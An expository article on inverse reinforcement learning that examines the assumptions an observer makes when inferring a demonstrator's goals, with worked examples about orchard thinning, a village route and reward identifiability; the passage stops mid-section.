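# Transparency assumptions in inverse reinforcement learning

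## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and what it assumes about the agent it watches

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything that can happen, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. IRL starts with observed behaviour and searches for the reward function that explains it. The observed agent is called the demonstrator, even if it does not intend to demonstrate anything, and the observer can be a person or an algorithm. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists uses ranging from helicopter manoeuvres, where a program learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, to predicting taxi routes.

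In June, a man thins the trees in an apple orchard by pulling off small green apples and dropping them in the grass, because a tree that carries fewer apples grows bigger ones. He counts a branch as finished when each cluster on it holds a single fruit. A visitor who has never worked on a farm might guess that he is clearing diseased fruit or sabotaging the crop. To understand him, the visitor needs to know both the task and this success criterion, and can't learn either from the apples in the grass. The apples still on the branch would help if the visitor thought to count them.

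The transparency assumption is that an observer can recognise the demonstrator's task, and what the demonstrator counts as success, from its behaviour. The inference in IRL works only where this assumption holds.

### From behaviour to reward

Most IRL work describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action. It has these parts:

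- A state s is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next, such as how many apples hang in each cluster and where the ladder stands.
- An action a is one of the things the agent can do there: pull a fruit, leave it, move the ladder.
- The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the state and the action.
- The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to each such step. Simpler versions depend on the state alone, or on the state and the action.
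- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now.
- A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

A run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on.

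Some invented numbers for the orchard illustrate this. The worker wants large apples. Pulling a surplus fruit gives him a reward of −1 now because of the effort, and one step later a thinned branch is worth 5 to him and a crowded branch is worth 2. With γ = 0.9, pulling has the value −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 and leaving has the value 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so he pulls. With γ = 0.3, the values are 0.5 and 0.6, so a worker with the same reward function leaves the fruit. His behavior depends on his reward function, his patience and the effects of his actions, and the observer sees only the combined result.

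*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether an observer of an optimal controller can recover the coefficients of the quadratic cost that the controller minimises. Economists worked on a similar problem in the 1970s, determining utility functions from observation. Stuart Russell posed the inverse reinforcement learning problem for machine learning in 1998. Arora and Doshi report that he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand.

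Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formalised the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They named two uses for it: learning a skill from someone who has it, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. Two of their three algorithms need the demonstrator's entire policy, while the third needs only a finite set of trajectories, which is what an observer usually has. They also found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, and proposed choosing the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from other policies.

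Estimating a policy from trajectories is the easier half of the job. If the worker meets a certain kind of cluster 200 times and pulls a fruit in 170 of them, the observer estimates π(pull | s) at 0.85. Cao and colleagues note that such estimates converge on the true policy as long as every state keeps recurring. This counting requires a record of states and actions. *IRL in General Environments*, a forum post on extending the method, objects that IRL work often doesn't explain how raw observations become this record. Someone has to decide, for example, that a twist of the wrist counts as the action "pull" and that a scratch of the nose doesn't count as an action.

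### Three models of how a goal produces behaviour

To infer a reward function from an agent's policy, an observer needs a decision model, which is an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes IRL algorithms as running this model backwards. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most current algorithms use one of three decision models.

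The oldest is optimality, the model of Ng and Russell. The demonstrator only ever takes a best action:

π(a | s) > 0 only if a maximises Q⋆(s, ·)

People make mistakes, so many algorithms assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator instead, one that takes better actions more often without being certain to take the best:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q⋆(s, a))

The sign ∝ means the observer computes the right-hand side for every available action and divides by the total, so the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the demonstrator picks at random, and as β grows its choices approach optimal. The patient orchard worker, whose two options differ in value by 1.7, pulls the surplus fruit with probability 0.85 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 3.

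The third model, maximum causal entropy, builds the randomness into what the agent is after. Its policy maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of its own choices:

π maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + λH(π(· | sₜ))]

Here H is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when the agent always takes the same action in a given state and largest when it takes every action equally often. Raising λ makes the agent's choices more uniform, and as λ falls to zero, the model reduces to the optimal agent.

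The policy that solves this problem also has the exponential form, with 1/λ in place of β, so it is easy to mistake for the Boltzmann-rational one. The two policies differ over several steps, because the entropy-maximising agent values having options later. Suppose that after thinning a branch the worker has two equally good ways to continue, each worth 5, while a crowded branch leaves him only one. The second option makes no difference to a Boltzmann-rational worker, who pulls with probability 0.85 at β = 1. An entropy-maximising worker with λ = 1 values the thinned branch at 5 + log 2, about 5.7, and pulls with probability 0.91.

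Skalse and Abate justify attributing the entropy term to a person with the example of a traveller who can take a direct train or a slightly faster route with several connections. Someone who knows they sometimes miss trains may well choose the direct one, and the entropy term roughly captures that preference for plans that still work after a mistake. This justification is loose, and the formula shouldn't be read as an account of human psychology.

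### Copying the worker, and learning what the worker wants

How much this matters depends on how the observer will use the answer. Someone building a thinning robot may not care what the worker wants. Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, fits a policy directly to the recorded states and actions, without a reward function. In a driving example from the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), cloning learns to turn right at a particular intersection, while IRL looks for the features of the driver's trajectories that explain the driving. People also use both strategies, and *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference From Demonstrations* (2024) describes a navigation task for studying how they choose between them.

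IRL can itself serve imitation, and then it can get the goal wrong and still succeed. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that their algorithm ends with a policy that performs close to the expert's, by the expert's own unknown standard, even though it may never recover that standard. The reason is simple if the reward is a weighted sum of features. A learner that collects the same discounted amount of every feature as the expert earns the same return, whatever the weights are. (The features do have to include whatever the expert cares about. Imitation of this kind needs less transparency, but it still needs some.)

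Skalse and Abate also hold that the inferred preferences must match the demonstrator's real intentions when the goal is to understand an agent's preferences and motives, but that for imitation they only need to help reproduce the demonstrator's behavior.

Predicting how an agent will act in a new environment, like understanding the agent, requires knowing its specific rewards. Suppose that every cluster in the recordings held one sound apple and several blemished ones. A robot that has learned "remove blemished apples" copies the worker perfectly there, but in a healthy orchard it leaves every cluster crowded. Cao and colleagues connect this with the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so a forecaster who has only fitted their past behaviour will misjudge what they do under the new policy.

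This also qualifies a standard argument for IRL. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell held that a reward function carries over to new conditions better than a policy does, because a small change in the environment can ruin a policy but leave the reward function as good as before. That is true of the demonstrator's actual reward function, but one that merely fits the recordings can fail in the next orchard, just as a cloned policy can. To address this problem, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the learner choose the environments in which the expert demonstrates.

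### The transparency assumption, taken apart

"Transparency assumption" is a convenient label for assumptions that IRL papers mostly state separately, if at all. The nearest established term, the "demonstration-by-expert" assumption of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), covers only the optimality of the behaviour. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from recorded data, assumes in separate clauses that the expert follows a Boltzmann form and that the demonstrations are informative enough to determine the reward parameters. *Getting to Know One Another* (2020), on collaboration between humans and robots, lists planning biases, risk sensitivity, false beliefs about the world and teaching as distinct reasons why a demonstration may not maximise reward.

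Transparency in IRL is an assumption the observer makes about the agent, but in robotics the word refers to a property that a designer gives the agent. *SLOT-V* (2022) uses it to mean a robot's ability to communicate its hidden internal state, and *Explicability?* (2018) surveys planning methods by which an agent reveals its intentions to an observer or hides them.

It divides into five conditions, and Bayes' rule shows where each one enters. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) writes the observer's inference as

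P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

where ζ is the observed trajectory. P(R) is how probable the observer thought the goal beforehand, P(ζ | R) is how probable the trajectory would be if that were the goal, and P(ζ) makes the results add up to one. Take two candidates for the orchard worker, large apples and as many apples as possible. For the second, swap the values, so that a crowded branch is worth 5 and a thinned one 2. At β = 1 a worker who wants large apples pulls with probability 0.85, and one who wants many apples pulls with probability 0.024. A single pull multiplies the odds in favour of large apples by 35, and an observer who started at even odds is now 97 per cent sure.

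**The true task and success criterion are among the candidates.** A goal the observer never listed has P(R) = 0, and no evidence can raise that probability. Suppose the visitor considers only "as many apples as possible" and "clear the diseased fruit", and that clearing disease also predicts a pull with probability 0.85. One pull then makes the visitor 97 per cent sure of disease, even though the right answer isn't on the list. The visitor can't detect the omission from the probabilities, because they always add up to one over the listed goals. This assumption normally fails to some degree. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the features observers use to build candidate rewards inevitably miss things the expert cared about.

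**Different goals produce different behaviour in the situations observed.** In the orchard where every cluster holds exactly one sound apple, thinning and clearing disease require pulling the same apples. P(ζ | R) is then equal for both goals, and even a thousand clusters leave the odds between them unchanged. A single cluster with two sound apples would help distinguish them, because thinning would remove one and clearing disease would leave both. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the general point that what a demonstration reveals about the reward depends on the counterfactuals, the alternatives the observer compares it with.

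**The decision model is right.** The decision model supplies P(ζ | R), so an error in it affects every conclusion. Suppose the worker is thinning and overlooks a pair of apples late in the afternoon. An observer who assumes optimality gives that oversight probability zero under thinning, so one missed pair permanently rules out the true goal. For a Boltzmann observer at β = 1, the oversight only shifts the odds by a factor of about six towards "as many apples as possible", and the next pull more than reverses this shift. But the Boltzmann model also makes assumptions, such as that the demonstrator behaves the same way throughout. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, point out that standard techniques tend to assume this, while people who are new to a task change what they do as they learn.

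**The observer is assumed to know what the demonstrator saw, believed and could do.** To compute P(ζ | R), the observer also needs a transition function and a list of available actions, and normally uses their own. If the worker has no ladder but the observer thinks he has one, the observer will infer that he prefers to leave the treetops crowded. The observer can make a similar mistake by misjudging the worker's beliefs. A man who thinks this variety sheds its surplus fruit without help will leave the clusters alone, even if he wants large apples as much as his neighbour does. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use the demonstrator's behaviour to infer its beliefs about how the world works. A demonstrator can also know the facts but plan with a simplified picture of them to save effort, a possibility that *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value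 Alignment* adds to the standard formula.

**The demonstrator is assumed to act for the task and not for an audience.** P(ζ | R) has no term for an observer. In plan recognition, an older field that infers an agent's goals and plans from its actions, Cohen, Perrault and Allen distinguished keyhole recognition from intended recognition in 1981. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (2013) explains that in keyhole recognition the observer watches an agent go about its business, while in intended recognition the agent acts so that the observer will understand. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), a thesis, adds obstructed recognition, in which the agent knows about the observer and deliberately interferes. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) found that the vast majority of methods assume keyhole recognition.

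The keyhole assumption, that the agent acts as if no one is watching, is a doubtful default for IRL because many demonstrators know they are demonstrating. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* advises designers to expect users to depart from expert behaviour to convey their objective. Other demonstrators change their behaviour for reasons that don't help the observer. An orchard worker on piece rates may thin the branches along the path carefully while the manager walks by, and hurry through the rest. Because thinning makes the remaining apples grow larger, an observer relying on the keyhole assumption would conclude that the worker prefers to have large apples near the path.

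## Listing the candidate tasks and what would count as success

An observer can only find a goal that is on its list of candidates. It usually defines the list by choosing a form for the reward function, such as a weighted sum of 20 features, which includes every goal of that form and excludes all others.

### Four forms of goal

The simplest candidate is a goal state, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. This suits errands, but it doesn't rank failures. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small grid with a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is only to reach the goal quickly, an agent that walks straight into the fire does no worse than one that never leaves the start.

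A weighted sum of features can express trade-offs:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …

Each feature φ measures something about the current step, and its weight w is how much the demonstrator cares about it. In a simulated factory with such a reward, joining two parts has weight 0.4 and painting each of them has weight 0.2, so joining is worth as much as painting both. IRL infers the weights, but someone has to choose the features beforehand. If the orchard visitor's features count blemished apples but not apples per cluster, no choice of weights can represent thinning as the goal.

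Some criteria depend on the whole history. Abel and colleagues mention the task of reaching a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal in under twenty. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for such criteria, adds operators like "always", "at the next step" and "until" to ordinary logic. It can express the rule "once the patient has refused, give no care until the patient asks for it", which requires remembering the patient's last signal.

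A norm specifies what an agent must, may or must not do under some condition. It can apply to a single step ("never enter this square") or to a history. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a grid agent that maximises reward only among the actions that best satisfy its norms, so it stays out of a forbidden corner however large the prize there. In a single grid, a large enough penalty on that corner has the same effect, so someone who observes only that grid can't tell the norm from the penalty. A larger prize in the corner could outweigh the penalty and lead the penalised agent to enter, while an agent following the norm would still stay out.

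### A criterion that no reward on single steps captures

A man walks his dog to the orchard and home again every day, either by the lane or across the field. He counts it as a good walk if he didn't take the same way twice, and doesn't care which way comes first. Suppose the state records only whether he is at home or at the orchard, and the action is the path he picks. Let the lane be worth a on the way out and c on the way back, and the field b on the way out and d on the way back. The four possible walks then have these returns:

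| Way out | Way back | Return | Good walk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lane | Field | a + γd | Yes |
| Field | Lane | b + γc | Yes |
| Lane | Lane | a + γc | No |
| Field | Field | b + γd | No |

The returns of the two good walks sum to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the returns of the two bad walks. So no values of a, b, c and d can give both good walks higher returns than both bad ones.

The dog walk has the same structure as an example by Abel and colleagues, in which the agent has two actions and must take a different one in each of two states. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can express. A Markov reward function is one that depends only on the current step. "Always move in the same direction" is another such task, on a grid where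 the state is the agent's position.

Such tasks aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a task in a finite environment or reports that none exists. They meant it for reward designers, but an observer could also write a suspected criterion as a set of acceptable policies and use the algorithm to check whether any reward function on the chosen states could express it.

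The result depends on what the state includes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) stresses that the result concerns rewards that are Markov in the same states as the environment. If the state also records which way the man walked out, a reward of 1 for coming home the other way is enough.

### Two routes to the village

Even two simple criteria can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a woman has to get to the village. The road takes 10 steps and always gets her there. A shortcut over a plank across the stream takes 4 steps and gets her there with probability 0.9. Otherwise she falls in and the trip ends.

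| Success criterion | Road | Shortcut | Better route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrive | 1 | 0.9 | Road |
| Spend few steps | −10 | −4 | Shortcut |

Taken literally, the second criterion would keep her at home, so this example assumes she has to set out. If both routes are open and she knows about them, the observer can tell from her choice which of the two criteria she has. If the plank is gone, or if it is there but she has never heard of it, she takes the road under either criterion, and the two recordings are the same step for step.

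She may well care about both. If arriving is worth V steps to her, the road scores V − 10 and the shortcut 0.9V − 4, so she takes the road when V is above 60. From one choice, the observer can learn only whether V is above or below 60.

Her patience also matters. If she cares only about arriving but would rather arrive sooner, she compares γ¹⁰ for the road with 0.9γ⁴ for the shortcut, and takes the shortcut if γ is below about 0.983. An observer who has fixed γ at 0.99 and assumes she chooses optimally will wrongly rule out "arrive" when he sees her on the plank. A candidate therefore has to include a discount factor, or a range of them, along with the reward.

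### Attempts that fail

Now suppose she takes the plank and falls in. The recording ends with a woman standing in a stream, and an observer who takes the last state for the goal will conclude that she wanted to get wet. The probability of a trajectory from a given start shows the mistake:

P(ζ | R) = π(a₀ | s₀) T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The chance of falling in is part of the transition function T. It is the same whatever she wants, so it cancels when the observer compares goals, and only her choices count as evidence. She didn't step off the bank, which is evidence that she didn't want a bath.

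Very young children seem to get this right. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested forty 18-month-olds, in four groups of ten, with five toys they could not have seen before. One was a dumbbell that comes apart with a hard pull. The first group watched an adult perform the intended act with each toy. The second group watched him try and fail three times with each toy, without showing disappointment. With the dumbbell, for instance, his hand slipped off the end. One control group saw no demonstration, and the other saw an adult handle the toys without attempting the act. Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy.

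Children who had seen only failed attempts produced the intended act in 40 of 50 trials, and children who had seen the act completed produced it in 38 of 50. The control groups produced it in 12 and 10 trials.

A second experiment used only the dumbbell and sixty other children. Half of them watched a person try and fail to pull it apart, and half watched a machine whose pincers pulled and slipped off much as the hand did. Of the children who watched the person, 60 per cent then pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 per cent of those who watched the machine. Apparently the children looked for a goal behind the movements only when a person made them. The control group that watched an adult handle the toys complicates this a little, because nine of its ten children copied at least one of his pointless movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. When nothing looked like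 a failed attempt, they seem to have taken the movement itself for the task.

IRL methods have mostly treated failures as noise and filtered them out. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, built a method that learns from two sets of recordings, one labelled as successes and the other as failures. It gives each feature two weights and adds them together. It adjusts the first until the learner collects as much of the feature as the successful demonstrators did, as in ordinary IRL. The second weight is

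wₖ = (μₖ − μ̃ₖ) / λ

where μₖ is how much of feature k the learner collects from the starting points of the failures, μ̃ₖ is how much the failed demonstrators collected, and λ controls how little the failures count. If the learner collides less often than they did, collisions get a negative weight, which pushes it further away from them.

Shiarlis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that has to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. Their method did better than ordinary IRL as measured by the true reward, even when the failed runs also headed for the target. In one comparison, ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, while the new method learned a low reward for the obstacle and its surroundings. They then used 47 recordings of an expert steering a real robot around people, plus 59 failed runs from a simulator. Nobody knew the true reward for this task,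 so they fitted reward functions to the recordings by IRL and treated those as the truth. The method also did well by that standard, but this is weaker evidence of whether it finds what a human driver wants.

In the simulations, the "failures" came from an agent with a different reward function, and for the real robot they came from people who deliberately drove into others or followed them around, so they weren't failed attempts. The method learns from them what to avoid, while Meltzoff's children had to work out what the adult was trying to do. Somebody must also label each recording, which requires already being able to recognise success. Xie, Li and Zhang, in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also combine failures with successful demonstrations, using Bayesian IRL.

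*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Tan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) deals with failures that nobody has labelled. Its algorithm assumes that the demonstrator repeatedly plans a little way ahead and carries out that partial plan. An agent that plans this way can get stuck, so getting stuck doesn't rule out the true goal. In one maze, the agent uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to a blue gem, without seeing that it needs two other keys to get there. It never reaches the gem, but the algorithm still infers that the gem is its goal.

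In a pilot study, eight people guessed the agent's goal in ten such recordings, six of which showed failed or inefficient plans. The algorithm's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, against 0.51 for Bayesian IRL with a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. The algorithm's advantage is less clear when measured by accuracy in identifying the true goal. Three quarters of the way through the maze recordings, it ranked the true goal first 74 per cent of the time. A version of Bayesian IRL that had access to the recordings in advance, which an observer working in real time wouldn't have, did so 80 per cent of the time. On mazes that five people had solved, the algorithm reached 79 per cent. The lists in these experiments held between three and twenty goals, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that people pursue far more goals than that.

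### Norms, reasons and what the demonstrator would have done

In reply to a proposal to teach machines human values through IRL, Arnold and colleagues object that behaviour doesn't show everything that matters about an action. In their view, people judge an act by the intention and reasons behind it, the norms in force, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. A record of where someone stood in a queue leaves out explanations they might give, such as "I'm here for a ticket" or "this is how a queue works".

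Arnold and colleagues give the example of a shop with a trinket that costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the customer. A shoplifter who gets caught loses 100. Buying the trinket yields 30 and stealing it yields 60 − 100p, where p is the chance of getting caught, so stealing is the better choice when p is below 0.3. They worry that a machine that learns from thieves will learn to steal. That is a serious problem for moral training, but the machine would still have correctly inferred what thieves want.

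The customer who pays when p is 0.5 is harder to understand. An honest customer and one who only fears the fine both pay, but they would act differently if nobody could catch them. Abel and colleagues give a formal counterpart. If two policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches, they earn the same return under every reward function, so no reward function can rank one above the other.

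Arnold and colleagues also argue that IRL can't represent some norms. For example, a guard who walks back and forth between two rooms through a hallway must always go on to the room he didn't just leave. If the state is only his position, every reward function has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the hallway, and that policy breaks the rule half the time.

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) propose inferring the norms themselves instead. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* describes a search for short temporal logic formulas that the demonstrator obeys much better than random behaviour would. Disobedience is measured by the smallest number of time steps that must be deleted from the record for the formula to hold, with later steps counting less. Comparing with random behaviour rules out formulas that are true whatever anyone does.

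To show where IRL falls short, Kasenberg and colleagues simulated a care robot that should give care if and only if the patient's last signal was a request for it. The state records whether the robot gave care at the previous step, and whether the patient has just asked for care or refused it. Each signal comes with probability 0.1 per step. They used a planner that follows the rule to produce 30 runs of 30 steps, then used IRL to fit a reward function to those runs. They ran 500 such trials, and in every one the resulting robot did the wrong thing on 30 to 70 per cent of the steps.

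They blame the missing memory, because the state doesn't contain the patient's current wish. But the state does contain the robot's last action, which matches that wish if the robot has obeyed so far. An ordinary reward on states and actions can therefore make the right behaviour optimal, by giving 1 for caring after a request, for holding off after a refusal, and for repeating the last action when there is no signal. The IRL in the experiment used one feature for each state and none for actions. Since the next state depends only on the robot's action and on chance, a reward on states alone favours the same action everywhere, and a robot that always gives care, or never does, is wrong about half the time. So the result is better evidence about the choice of features than about norms.

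Even so, the reward that works represents consent poorly. If a fault made the robot start caring for a patient who had refused, the robot would continue under this reward until the next signal.

Norm inference itself has had an easier test. In 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid, the demonstrator followed a random reward function and no norm. In many cases, a robot that obeyed the inferred formulas earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. Kasenberg and colleagues say their method could find the consent rule in principle but would take a long time.

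A defender of IRL can reply that the state should include the patient's current wish. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that anyone who knows which piece of history to add practically knows the norm already, while an observer who stores the whole history never sees the same state twice and so can't generalise. They accept that a method could learn both the reward and what to remember, and might then handle such norms.

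A reward can also be made up of several numbers per step. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such rewards can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For the dog walk, one number could count trips by the lane and another trips across the field, and success would need one trip of each kind. The paper leaves an algorithm for checking its conditions to future work.

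Memory and richer rewards address the argument about the guard, but they don't help with the two customers. Norm inference doesn't help there either, because a formula that fits one customer's payments fits the other's equally well. The hybrid design that Arnold and colleagues favour also lets people state norms in words. If the customers answer honestly, asking them may be more useful than any change to the form of the reward.

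### Signs that the true criterion is missing

Since the probabilities don't reveal a missing criterion, the observer has to look for one in the mismatch between predictions and behaviour.

Suppose the observer watches the woman on 20 mornings when the plank is in place. She takes the road on the 12 mornings when she is carrying eggs and the plank on the 8 when she isn't. If her choices were random with respect to the eggs, the chance of such a perfect split would be 1 in 125,970, so her criterion has something to do with eggs arriving whole. But the observer's list of features doesn't include eggs. With "arrive" as the criterion, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 4 would be expected to take the road 60 per cent of the time, which matches her record exactly, so the observer might conclude that she wants to arrive and is a bit careless.

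Fitting β obscured this by treating the missing feature as noise. It helps to list a "something else" candidate that gives every action equal probability. The "arrive" model makes the 20 choices only 1.5 times as probable as coin-flipping does, so it is a poor explanation. A rule of "road with eggs, plank without" that holds 95 per cent of the time makes them about 250,000 times as probable as the "arrive" model does. An observer who tries enough features will eventually find one that fits by accident, so the egg rule should also predict her choices on new mornings before anyone relies on it.

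Errors with a pattern can have causes other than a missing criterion. The observer may have the wrong decision model, or the woman may believe that the plank is more dangerous than it is. A missing criterion is more likely when the errors follow something she could care about, like the eggs.

Another sign is an inferred reward that changes from one task to the next. If the observer fits the egg mornings and the other mornings separately, arriving is worth more than 60 steps to her on egg mornings and less than 60 on the others. The most likely explanation is that the observer forgot a feature, but Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them. In that case, adding more features of the current step won't help, and the observer needs a different form of goal.

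The demonstrator's stopping point is evidence too. If the worker in the orchard is clearing diseased fruit, as the visitor believes, the visitor expects him to move on once a branch has no blemished apples left. If the worker stays and pulls off two sound ones, the visitor should look for another criterion.

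## Testing whether behaviour can tell the candidate goals apart

Even if the true goal is on the observer's list, the decision model is right, and the observer can watch for as long as they like, several goals may predict exactly the same behaviour. The feasible set contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour under the decision model. The observer needs to know how big this set is and whether the goals in it differ in a way that matters.

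For an optimal demonstrator, the feasible set always contains a constant reward, which pays the same for every action in every state. This is the extreme case of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell described. If everything pays the same, every policy earns the same return, so every policy is optimal. The orchard worker's thinning is then consistent with his not caring about anything. It is also consistent with a reward of 1 for whatever he does in each state and 0 for everything else. (Cao and colleagues allow any positive amount in each state, which is too generous, because an agent may give up a small payment to reach a state with a large one.)

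Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the constant reward gives the wrong impression that IRL can never identify a reward. Whether a constant reward fits the observed behaviour depends on the decision model. An entropy-maximising demonstrator with a constant reward would take every action equally often, so an observer who sees it take one of two actions 80 per cent of the time can rule out the constant reward.

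### One free number per state

Cao and colleagues worked out the whole feasible set for an entropy-maximising demonstrator. Let V(s) be the value of state s, which is the return the demonstrator expects from s onwards, including its bonus for randomness. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. The demonstrator then chooses with probability

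π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ]

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

An observer with unlimited data knows the policy and the transition function, and in this analysis is also assumed to know γ and λ. The only remaining unknown in the formula is V. Cao and colleagues proved that if V is replaced with any numbers v(s), one for each state, a demonstrator with the resulting reward function behaves exactly as observed.

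The proof uses the fact that the values of an entropy-maximising agent satisfy V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where the sum runs over actions. If the observer builds R from v and computes Q using v, each term in that sum equals π(a | s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities add to one, so the right-hand side equals v(s), and v satisfies the equation.

The second step shows that no other values satisfy it. If others did, any excess over v in one state could only come from excesses one step later, which discounting shrinks by a factor of γ. The largest excess would then be at most γ times itself, so it can't be positive. The same argument applied to shortfalls shows that the values can't be lower than v either.

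Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 5 actions, a reward function has 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40, because the fifth probability in each state follows from the other four. This leaves 10 free numbers, one per state. One of them doesn't matter, since raising every v(s) by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward. The other nine reflect a real ambiguity, because an action can be attractive for its immediate reward or for the states it leads to, and the policy reveals only the combined effect.

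### A deposit at B

Suppose an agent moves between two places, A and B. At each step it can stay or move, and moving always works. It moves from A with probability 0.8 and stays in B with probability 0.8. Let γ = 0.9 and λ = 1.

If v is zero in both places, the reward of each action is the logarithm of its probability. We call this the habit reward. Setting v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 10 gives another member of the feasible set, the deposit reward.

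| Step | Habit reward | Deposit reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Move from A to B | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Stay in B | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Move from B to A | −1.61 | 8.39 |

The deposit reward is far higher for leaving B than for any other step, but an agent with this reward stays in B four times out of five, just like an agent with the habit reward.

One column gives 9 less reward than the other for moving to B, 10 more for leaving B, and 1 more for each step of staying in B. A reward one step later counts for 0.9 of its amount, so the extra 10 for leaving on the next step is worth 9 now, which cancels the 9 lost by entering. If the agent stays a step before leaving, it gets an extra 1 now and 10 a step later, which are together worth 10 now, the same as leaving immediately. These differences therefore give the agent no reason to enter B or leave it.

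Such a change is called potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step, where Φ is any function of the state. Here Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10. Over a whole trajectory, the γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the discounted −Φ(s₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way, leaving only −Φ(s₀). So every policy's return increases by 10 when the trajectory starts in B and is unchanged when it starts in A.

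| Policy | Habit, from A | Deposit, from A | Habit, from B | Deposit, from B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settle in B | −2.23 | −2.23 | −2.23 | 7.77 |
| Keep moving | −8.80 | −8.80 | −9.53 | 0.47 |
| Settle in A | −16.09 | −16.09 | −16.09 | −6.09 |

These returns leave out the bonus for randomness, which is the same under both rewards. The two rewards rank all policies alike, including those not in the table, so we can use either to work out what the agent should do next. But they differ greatly on whether the agent is rewarded for leaving B, and we can't tell from the behaviour which is right unless something about the situation changes, such as the discount factor.

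Cao and colleagues also demonstrated the problem numerically. They generated a random environment with 10 states and 5 actions, and gave an algorithm the exact policy and transition function to rule out sampling error. Starting from six random guesses, the algorithm searched for a reward that reproduced the policy. The reward it found reproduced the policy's probabilities with errors on the order of a ten-thousandth, but it wasn't the true reward.

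### Checking a pair of candidates

An observer with two candidates can find out before watching anything whether an entropy-maximising agent's behaviour could ever separate them. Subtract one reward function from the other and call the difference D. The candidates predict the same policy exactly when some v satisfies

D(s, a) = v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

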